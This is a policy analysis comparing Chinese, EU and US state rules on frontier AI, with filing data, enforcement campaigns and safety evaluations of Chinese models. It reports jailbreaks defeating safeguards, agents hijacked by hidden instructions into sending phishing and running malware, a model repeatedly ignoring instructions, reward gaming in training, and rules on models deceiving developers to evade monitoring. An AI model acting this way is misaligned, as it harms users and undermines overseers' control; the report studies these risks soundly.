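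The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models before release under voluntary agreements. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes these tests as focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. China's filing standard barely mentions the dangers they cover, but a Chinese company must complete the filing before it can launch a public chatbot.

State law partly fills the gap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers usually offer one model across the country. That standard could be fragile, since Congress can override state law.

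### The regimes point by point

The table leaves out the EU's high-risk rules and America's voluntary tests.

| Point | China | European Union | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers duties | A public service; filing if it can influence or mobilize the public | A general-purpose model on the market; heavier duties above 10²⁵ FLOP or by designation | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
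| State action before launch | Regulator must accept the filing | None; the company notifies the Commission | None; New York and Illinois require company registration |
| Main risks named | Political content, discrimination, harm to users | Threats to safety and fundamental rights, loss of control | Weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by AI, loss of control |
| Who checks | The company or an agency it hires, then the regulator | The company, then the Commission | The company; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
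| What the public sees | A filing entry, but not the safety assessment | A summary of training content | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments; redacted audits in Illinois |
| Penalties | Orders to correct or suspend the service; penalties under data and cybersecurity laws | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
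| Internal use and research | Outside the filing rules; ethics review may apply | Research exempt before market release; some internal use counts as release | Internal use covered; New York exempts academic research at accredited universities |

Maximum fines are a poor measure of what a rule costs companies. A Chinese company that waits three months for regulators to accept its chatbot loses three months of sales without breaking any law, while an American company that complies with SB 53 can launch on the day it publishes its report.

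### One model under each regime

Suppose that in 2028 a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses the model internally for three months, launches a public chatbot and then releases the model's weights, or trained parameters. Under the laws already adopted, its duties depend on whether it does this in China, the EU or the three American states.

In China, the company does not have to file anything during training. It would still be wise to screen its data to the filing standard, which it will have to meet later. Its ethics committee may also have to review the project. If the company plans to put the model on the EU market, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, the company becomes a frontier developer when training begins. It needs a published safety framework, and New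 York and Illinois require a disclosure statement before it develops the model there.

The rules differ most over the three months of internal use. China's filing rules still don't apply. In the EU, whether the AI Act applies depends on how the company uses the model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But the Commission considers a model already on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Experiments with the model would probably be exempt, but using it to run a paid service would not. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which uses are exempt.

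The American state laws cover both kinds of internal use. The company's framework must address the risk that the model gets around oversight inside the company. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the company must send state officials summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the model deceives its developers to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, the company must report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. These reports stay confidential, and the laws do not let officials order the company to stop using the model.

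Before launching a model, a Chinese company must pass its own security assessment, file its algorithm and wait for the regulator's approval. In the EU, all the duties for systemic-risk models apply at launch, but the company doesn't need prior permission. In the American states, the company publishes its transparency report and launches. It can also choose to give federal officials access to the model for up to a month beforehand.

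Releasing the weights adds the fewest legal duties. China's Interim Measures do not address open release, though another company that builds a public chatbot on the weights must itself deal with the regulator. In the EU, the original company keeps all its duties because the model carries systemic risk. Someone who modifies the model becomes a provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute, which for this model is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most people who remove a model's safeguards would use far less.

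The state laws count making a model available for copying or modification as deployment. But they require a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, so it is unclear whether the company must issue a second report when it releases the weights of a model its chatbot already uses. No regime in the example bans the release in advance. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither a Chinese suspension order nor a European fine can retrieve the copies.

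### Is China stricter?

China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does when it comes to content control. The American laws compared here contain nothing like China's tests on "socialist core values", and no American regulator has to accept a chatbot before the public can use it. China also has national rules on recommendation algorithms, labels for AI-generated content and AI companions, while the United States has no comparable federal AI statute.

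China and the United States differ less in social protection than a list of their AI laws suggests. *China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, contrasts Chinese rules set in advance with American reliance on voluntary commitments and on lawsuits after harm. A large damages award can restrain a company as much as a regulation can, though only after someone has been hurt and has managed to sue.

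*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation on official documents from 2017 to 2024, found that binding legislation accounted for 37.9 per cent of references to regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents. This doesn't settle the comparison either, because the figure measures how often the documents mention legislation, not how much the legislation costs a developer. The study period also ends before the three American state laws took effect.

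Binding rules on frontier risk are stricter in the United States than in China. A large American developer must disclose how it handles the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and must report on internal use, while China's filing rules require neither.

China's published AI rules do little to regulate dangerous capabilities. The new ethics reviews could change this, depending on the standards still in preparation. Chinese officials also have more discretion than the published rules suggest. Because a regulator can leave a filing unanswered, it could hold back a chatbot over its knowledge of pathogens, even though the standard sets no pass mark for that. The rules don't show whether officials would do so.

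The United States regulates such capabilities only in part, which people who make this claim often overlook. California's SB 53 lets the state penalize a company for hiding a danger or breaking its own framework. But it would not forbid the release of a model that could help build a biological weapon if the company's framework allowed the release and the company reported the risk honestly. Other laws might still make the company liable for the damage.

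Chinese officials can stop a launch but have no published test for the most dangerous abilities. Officials in California receive information about those abilities, but SB 53 gives them no power to stop a launch. The EU comes closest to filling both gaps, because developers must reduce the risk and a regulator can restrict a model's access to the market. EU law also applies to foreign companies, so a Chinese developer that offers a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe has stricter published duties on frontier risk there than at home.

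## How the rules are applied and how Chinese models test

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filing for 1,245 generative AI services in China, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Operators had also registered 955 apps that run on a model already on file. These totals count only accepted applications, so they do not show how often regulators turn one down.

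### Filings since 2023

The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. It accepted 446 more in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) lists 48 new filings in January and February 2026. Digital Policy Alert also lists another 72 in March and April.

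| Period | New filings | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 |

The CAC accepted about 50 services a month in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 37 a month in 2025. Officials may have become more lenient, more companies may be applying, or applicants may have learned to meet the standard. The count alone can't separate these explanations. The list would grow by 120 if 150 companies applied and the CAC accepted 80 per cent of them, or if 200 applied and it accepted 60 per cent. The CAC's latest notice gives no figures for applications, refusals, waiting times or how often officials sent a company back to correct its model.

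China gained 55,000 new generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28 per cent more than a year earlier, according to official figures in MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026). The monthly rate of filings rose by about a third, so growth in the industry could explain most of the increase even if officials were as strict as before. The comparison is rough because many start-ups build on someone else's model and only have to register. The tests and pass marks have also been public since 2024, so applicants can check privately whether a chatbot is likely to pass.

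The evidence for leniency is indirect. Companies apply through the CAC's local offices, and local governments treat filings as an economic achievement. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises more than 200 filed models, 30 per cent of the national total. Local officials who want such numbers have a reason to help companies pass. They could explain the tests better or check the answers less carefully, and the published totals would look the same either way.

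App registrations, which follow a simpler procedure, have grown faster than filings. They rose from 46 in the first two months of 2026 to 224 in September and October. An established service may also have to return to the regulator. For example, Apple completed a filing in November 2026 to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline published with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

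Some companies waited months for approval after the rules took effect in 2023. If the wait is now a few weeks, filing delays companies much less than it did. Filing is still a serious limit on speed if the wait remains several months, though this would not be visible from the growing list. The CAC could show which is true by publishing the application and acceptance dates of each filing.

### Action against products already online

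The CAC also runs campaigns against AI products already in use. In July 2026 it announced that, in the first phase of one campaign, officials had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed more than six million items of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

The first figure is surprisingly large. The two official lists together held only 2,200 services and apps at the end of October, so at least 11,800 of the products in the campaign can't have been on either list. Some didn't need to be, since the duty covers only services that could influence or mobilize the public. Still, many AI products evidently reach Chinese users without going through a procedure that looks strict on paper. The word for "dealt with" (处置) could cover anything from an order to fix a fault to removal from app stores, so the total doesn't show how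 many companies lost sales.

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes enforcement as intensifying during 2026, mainly because of the labelling duties and new sector-specific rules. The campaign, like the labels, mixes social protection with content control. "Illegal information" can mean pornography or separatism, and the campaign's totals do not break it down by type. They also identify no action against a company over the risk that its model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape control.

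Chinese officials have few binding testing requirements to enforce for frontier AI. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan says in an interview summarized by ChinAI (2026), a newsletter of translations from Chinese, that China's frontier rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly.

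Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led work on one of the draft AI laws, is more critical. In an essay summarized by AI Safety in China, Zhou complains of weak implementation, poor coordination and unclear authority, and calls for the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an existential risk. China's leaders could probably stop a company without such a law, as their treatment of Alibaba suggests, but the company would not know in advance which test result would lead them to stop it.

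### What Chinese testers have found

The best Chinese figures on how models handle dangerous requests come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In July 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. Testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code.

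AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get around refusals, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. They resisted malicious requests to rewrite code 53.7 per cent of the time. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

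All three companies also run chatbots for the Chinese public, so they know how to train a model to pass the filing tests. Their coding models were still vulnerable to fairly simple misuse.

CAICT has little reason to exaggerate such failures, because its parent ministry promotes the industry and it needs companies to take part. For the 2026 round, companies register their models for assessment and CAICT then issues certificates. According to ChinAI, CAICT has kept most of its published results anonymous, so a company with a high-risk model suffers little embarrassment. But CAICT's friendly ties to developers make the bad averages more believable.

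CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6 per cent of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote out before answering touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of "content security risk". It gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very severe but seemed unlikely to occur soon. Its November 2025 report on AI safety left out biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, although its president had earlier spoken about their importance.

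Concordia AI, which publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter, tests models more directly for frontier risk. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a risk index that rises with its dangerous abilities and falls with stronger safeguards. The first edition covered 15 developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest index on record had risen over a year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. The record cannot fall, even if most models become safer, because it reflects the riskiest model so far.

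The results for individual developers are more useful. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout the year. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax had early spikes, then improved in areas including cyberattacks. Concordia wants governments and companies to take these risks seriously, so it has some interest in worrying results, but it has no obvious reason to make Chinese models look worse than American ones.

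In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, and the change in method may explain part of the increase.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also tests models for frontier risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory's latest tests, which cover five areas of risk. The laboratory's framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. No model crossed a red line in the first round of tests, in 2025. The laboratory can't make a company stop if its model does cross one.

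Late in 2025, researchers from the laboratory and two other Chinese institutions also tested seven leading models on more realistic cyberattacks. No model got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and the researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat. A year later, Chinese models are much better at such attacks.

### What American testers have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, names the models it tests and publishes results for each. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When it published its first results on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's mission gives it a reason to look for failures in Chinese models, but its methods and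 some of its later findings are less one-sided than Lutnick's remarks.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek and four American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow these instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

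DeepSeek may have since fixed some of this. When CAISI tested the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it published results on ability and cost but none on safeguards.

A test of another company's model gave a more mixed picture. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes three kinds of dangerous behaviour:

- CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
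- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.
- In ten tasks that asked it to work step by step on an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, it never refused.

The samples are small, so a model that refused a quarter of exploit tasks would still have about a 6 per cent chance of refusing none out of ten. But the contrast with the 30 malicious requests is too large to be chance. GLM-5.2 apparently responded more to how a request sounded than to what the work could be used for.

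GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking well. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. The model withstood more rounds of attacks written specifically for it than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. Resistance to hijacking protects the developer's own customers, who may leave if an agent leaks their passwords. Refusing to build exploits mostly protects people who aren't customers, and it annoys security professionals who need exploits to test their own systems. Commercial interest could therefore explain much of this pattern without regulatory pressure.

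British and American officials found the same weakness in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. In a simulated company network, the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack. In one attempt out of ten, it completed all 32, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result shows more of a danger to small, poorly protected networks than to a bank's network.

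The most alarming results concern GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards switched on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they gain if customers consider Chinese models unsafe. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

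The security firm Irregular reached a compatible result. In its tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. That behaviour is closer to loss of control than to misuse, since the person giving the instructions should be in charge.

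CAISI tested the safeguards of Chinese and American models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai adds to its own service, but tested the closed American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters on. This is the right comparison for assessing the risk from criminals who download Chinese models. Such users can also remove a model's learned refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. But China's filing rules cover public services in China, and a test of Z.ai's own chatbot in Chinese might give a better result.

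### What Chinese developers do themselves

The safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 is not legally binding, and their disclosures since then have been uneven. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, grades leading developers on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that Z.ai shared more than before about how it assesses risks. This placed it alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in this respect, although reviewers found all such disclosures incomplete.

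Greater openness about the process has not always meant published results. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported coding scores that compared the model with Claude. CAISI found no results from the company on cyberattack ability, hijacking or safeguards. Customers had to wait for a foreign government to report that the model would build exploits on request.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI in the United States, and Mistral in France. The institute calls inadequate safety a global rather than regional problem. Mistral's last place counts against the expectation that strict laws make companies careful, but the EU's regulator gained the power to fine model developers only after the grades came out.

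Several Chinese companies took safety steps in the autumn of 2026. AI Safety in China reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department, that DeepSeek was working to stop its agents from gaming the measures of success used in training, and that Kimi had restricted help with cyberattacks. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had already held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks for security checks and offered its most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. Anthropic's results suggest that the checks did not fix the safeguards. No filing rule required these companies' steps, which are too recent to judge by their effects.

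### Political answers and dangerous requests

Chinese models give different political answers. CAISI asks models questions on which the Communist Party has a position and measures what share of the Party's talking points the answers support. In Chinese, the answers of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking supported about 26 per cent of them, as many as those of the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. In English the figure was 7 per cent, and in Spanish and Arabic it was very low.

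Part of this gap would probably exist without any filing rules, because censors have shaped much of the Chinese text that models learn from. But the gap also suits a company that has to satisfy a regulator at home and sell to customers abroad, because the same model can be cautious in Chinese, which Chinese officials are most likely to check, and fairly open in other languages.

In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) argues that Chinese AI governance is a means of political control, not of safety in the Western sense. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) likewise describes political requirements as increasingly part of the design of Chinese AI systems. Remler goes too far in two respects. The ban on virtual partners for minors has little to do with the Party's power. Remler also writes that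 ideological alignment deepens with every new model, but Kimi K2 Thinking was no more censored in Chinese than a DeepSeek model from several months earlier, and it was less censored in English.

There is only weak evidence that regulation has changed how Chinese models respond to dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, while less than a year earlier DeepSeek's best model had answered nearly all of them under a jailbreak. The tests and companies differed, but Chinese developers can clearly train a model to refuse such requests when they want to. The filing process may have helped a little, because it makes companies practise on large sets of single questions that a model should recognize and decline, and requests that openly mention a crime pose a similar problem.

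Agent tasks pose a different problem because each step of an attack can look like ordinary programming. The filing standard has no test for them, and neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to work on exploits. Chinese regulators have so far had the most success with the behaviour they measure. If they added exploit tasks to the filing tests, with a pass mark as strict as the one for political questions, companies would have a strong reason to improve their public chatbots. The tests would have much less effect on downloaded models.

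## How Chinese policy changed as confidence and growth changed

Beijing has loosened and tightened its control of AI several times since 2017. The Carnegie Endowment proposed in July 2025 that China's leaders relax the rules and use technology to raise growth when they think the country is behind in technology, and reassert political control when they feel strong. In this account, strong growth also encourages tighter control, because a booming economy can absorb costs from strict rules that a struggling one can't. If this is right, knowing how Beijing rates its AI companies and its economy can help predict whether the next rules will favour speed or restraint.

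In this hypothesis, restraint means mostly content control, along with political control over companies. The table gives the study's four periods. The latest growth figure comes from China Briefing.

| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economic growth | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Low, still catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | High | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Technology crackdown, first binding AI rules |
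| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI |
| Since early 2025 | High after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak; 4.5% in the third quarter of 2026 | Mixed |

### Investment first, then a crackdown

The first period began with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council published in July 2017. Its goal was to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work, and the CAC had only a marginal role.

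The plan directed state venture capital funds towards AI. The state had already been setting up such funds since 2005, on average 238 a year between 2013 and 2018. Private investors kept mostly to the coast, so these funds also brought AI investment to inland provinces. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017, ahead of the United States at 38 per cent. The plan came out halfway through 2017, so it can't explain the whole increase.

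Even in this lenient period, officials expected to regulate later. The plan called for a preliminary framework of AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, according to *China's AI Law* (2025), a post on Geopolitechs, a blog by an analyst at a large Chinese technology company.

The crackdown began in November 2020, when regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. In 2021 they fined Alibaba and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some companies, and the government destroyed most of the private tutoring industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) became the dominant technology regulator and wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

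At the time, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition and China published more AI research than any other country, which helps explain why leaders expected strict rules to do little harm. *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) describes the crackdown as an attempt to steer the technology industry in what policymakers saw as a healthier direction without stopping its growth. The crackdown mostly targeted monopolies, finance and data, and only the two algorithm regulations bear directly on AI.

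Confidence explains these two periods better than growth does. From 2017 to 2019 the economy grew faster than in any later year except 2021, yet the rules stayed loose. The crackdown started in 2020, the year of the first pandemic lockdowns, when the economy grew by only 2.3 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment writes that 2025 was the first time since 2017 that confidence and growth had moved in opposite directions, but by its own figures they had already diverged in the first period.

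### The draft of April 2023

By the end of 2022 Beijing had suffered several setbacks. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October, ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and people had protested in the streets against pandemic lockdowns. The hypothesis predicts looser rules in these conditions, but on 11 April 2023 the CAC published an extremely strict draft regulation on generative AI.

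Article 4 of the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), translated by DigiChina, required that AI-generated content "shall be true and accurate". Article 7 told providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. If a model produced forbidden output, the company had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence.

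No chatbot could meet the first demand. In DigiChina's *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions, Kimball Chen explains that language models learn patterns in text and have no inherent grasp of truth. Even a model trained only on true sentences can combine them into a false one. The demand on training data was hardly more realistic, because developers gather text from too many websites for anyone to check it all. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, predicted in the same collection that Chinese groups would struggle to assemble the datasets needed to keep up with foreign rivals.

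Chinese scholars objected in public, and China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI* collects their arguments. Zhang Ping of Peking University thought it impractical to make developers verify the accuracy of their data, and suggested settling copyright disputes afterwards through compensation. Wang Bin of Nankai University argued that rules imposed too early keep an industry from maturing. Zan Lingxiao, who works in a local prosecutor's office, wanted the law to target people who use AI to spread misinformation.

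Some experts wanted more control. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's "Great Firewall" of internet censorship, was concerned with content control and warned that chatbots could manipulate users and so threaten the state. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose concern was closer to the risks of the most advanced AI, wanted safety testing to take priority over making AI more capable.

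Companies also lobbied for changes to the draft. Baidu, which had opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to invited users a month before the draft came out, did so quietly. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other companies among those whose feedback appears to have shaped the final text. The comment period closed on 10 May. The CAC approved a revised version internally on 23 May, and seven agencies issued it on 10 July.

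### What the July text changed

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider ensures truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to increase them |
| Forbidden output | Retraining within three months | Prompt removal, correction of the model and a report to regulators; no fixed deadline for retraining |
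| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that could influence or mobilize the public |
| Over-reliance on AI | Provider protects all users | Provider protects minors |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No explicit ban |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension, no fine |

The wording on accuracy made the biggest difference. The draft required accurate data, while Article 7 of the Chinese central government's final text, issued in July, requires companies to "employ effective measures to increase the quality of training data". Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from judging results to judging conduct. If a chatbot gave the wrong date for a battle, the company would have broken the draft rule however hard it had tried to prevent mistakes. Under the final text, it can defend itself by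 showing that it filtered its data and tested its model.

The new limit on security assessments followed a proposal by seven Chinese scholars. Some of the other concessions were smaller than they look. The July text exempts research that never reaches the public, but Sun and Zeng read the Chinese wording of the draft as already limited to public services. The maximum fine that regulators dropped was about $14,000, too little to worry Baidu, and they kept the far more threatening power to suspend a service.

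Under duties added in the July text, users as well as providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", and companies must give inspectors technical and data support. Regulators dropped demands that would have held back developers but kept the political prohibitions, the content control that mattered most to the Party. They would now tolerate a factual error such as a wrong date for a battle, but still not a statement in favour of separatism.

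The hypothesis better explains why China softened the text than why the CAC wrote such a strict draft five months after ChatGPT's release. It is also unclear how much economic weakness contributed. The Carnegie Endowment points to youth unemployment of 21.3 per cent in June 2023, but the CAC had approved its revision in May, too early for that figure to influence it, though officials already knew that the economy was in trouble.

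The NDRC's signature is better evidence than the number of signatures, because the NDRC's job is to promote growth and the text it signed has three new articles in favour of innovation. The number means less because the CAC had also issued the drafts of its two earlier algorithm regulations alone, and other agencies joined it for the final versions (Sheehan, 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*).

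### The general AI law

In its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, the State Council listed an AI law among the drafts it was preparing to send to the legislature. The Carnegie Endowment counts the law's delay as part of the turn towards growth after ChatGPT. But the State Council dropped the law from its plan only in May 2025, four months after DeepSeek-R1 had restored Beijing's confidence. It promised instead to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) concluded that the law had not moved up the government's list of priorities. If confidence alone drove tightening, the law should have moved forward that spring.

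The legal scholar Zhang Linghan denied that the new wording was a retreat, pointing out that other laws, such as the Stamp Tax Law, had dropped out of annual plans and passed later. Officials have since sounded more eager to legislate. According to Caixin, Justice Minister He Rong said in March 2026 that research on AI legislation would speed up that year. The NDRC made its own promise in November.

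The formal plans do not yet reflect these speeches. The State Council calls for faster work on an AI law only in the introduction to its 2026 plan. The plan, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists 14 draft laws for submission to the legislature and 28 more in preparation, but none of them is an AI law.

The delay is also ambiguous evidence of speed, since a new law could loosen some of the present rules.

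### A test in 2025 and 2026

After January 2025, Chinese models looked strong while the economy did not. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter from a year earlier. Chinese rules should therefore have become tighter if policy depended more on confidence than on growth, and stayed loose if growth mattered more.

The Carnegie Endowment saw early signs of tightening and expected more if the economy improved, but left open what would happen otherwise. Its examples included the new labelling rules and unusual controls on DeepSeek. Provincial officials reportedly screened the company's potential investors, and some employees had to hand in their passports. Those controls protect the company's secrets and may slow its recruitment and fundraising, but they don't limit what its models can do.

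Most of the evidence from the rest of 2025 pointed towards leniency. The AI+ programme, issued in August, called for improving security assessment and filing and for flexible, tiered governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. A month later, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC "has not rushed to issue new hard laws" since its generative AI regulation and was using non-binding frameworks instead.

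But enforcement had become more visible. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator announced what Geopolitechs calls the first public penalties against Chinese AI companies under the generative AI rules. Officials had ordered three companies to fix faults before putting their services back online, but the companies restored them without approval. In the wider campaign, regulators also found a website that cloned a user's voice without consent and others that generated pornography or guides to exposing people's private information.

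China added new limits in April 2026, with rules on ethics review and AI companions. The country's largest developers had begun switching off AI characters before the companion rules took effect in July, the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. The NDRC was one of the five agencies behind the companion rules, so even the economic planners accepted these limits on the industry. By September, a national campaign against AI misuse had led to action against more than 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts, according to People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors.

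The agencies had also repeated their 2023 pattern of loosening rules after a draft drew criticism. When the draft companion rules came out, the compliance manager Chen He complained of "very high compliance obligations" and predicted that AI companies would object together, in comments translated in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. The final rules were looser for services used by adults.

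Courts have been fairly lenient towards developers too. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that the Supreme People's Court uses a fault-based standard for generative AI software, so a person harmed by a chatbot must show that the provider was at fault. This resembles the July 2023 text, under which companies are judged by their efforts. The court's official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous.

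China tightened some rules in 2026 even though its economy was not booming. Growth was 4.5 per cent in the third quarter, slower than in 2023, so the timing modestly supports the view that confidence affects policy more than growth does. But the hypothesis concerns a state reasserting ideological control, and most of the new limits protect users, especially children. A government worried about children's attachment to chatbots might have acted regardless of how the economy was doing.

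### Other explanations

Three earlier periods are very little evidence for a rule. If each had been equally likely to turn out strict or lenient, a prediction made in advance would have had a one-in-eight chance of matching all three by luck. But this rule was proposed afterwards, and the periods begin and end roughly where policy changed, which makes a good match easier to find. The strict draft of April 2023 also falls in the lenient third period, and the deepfake rules, which the study counts as part of the crackdown, took effect in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

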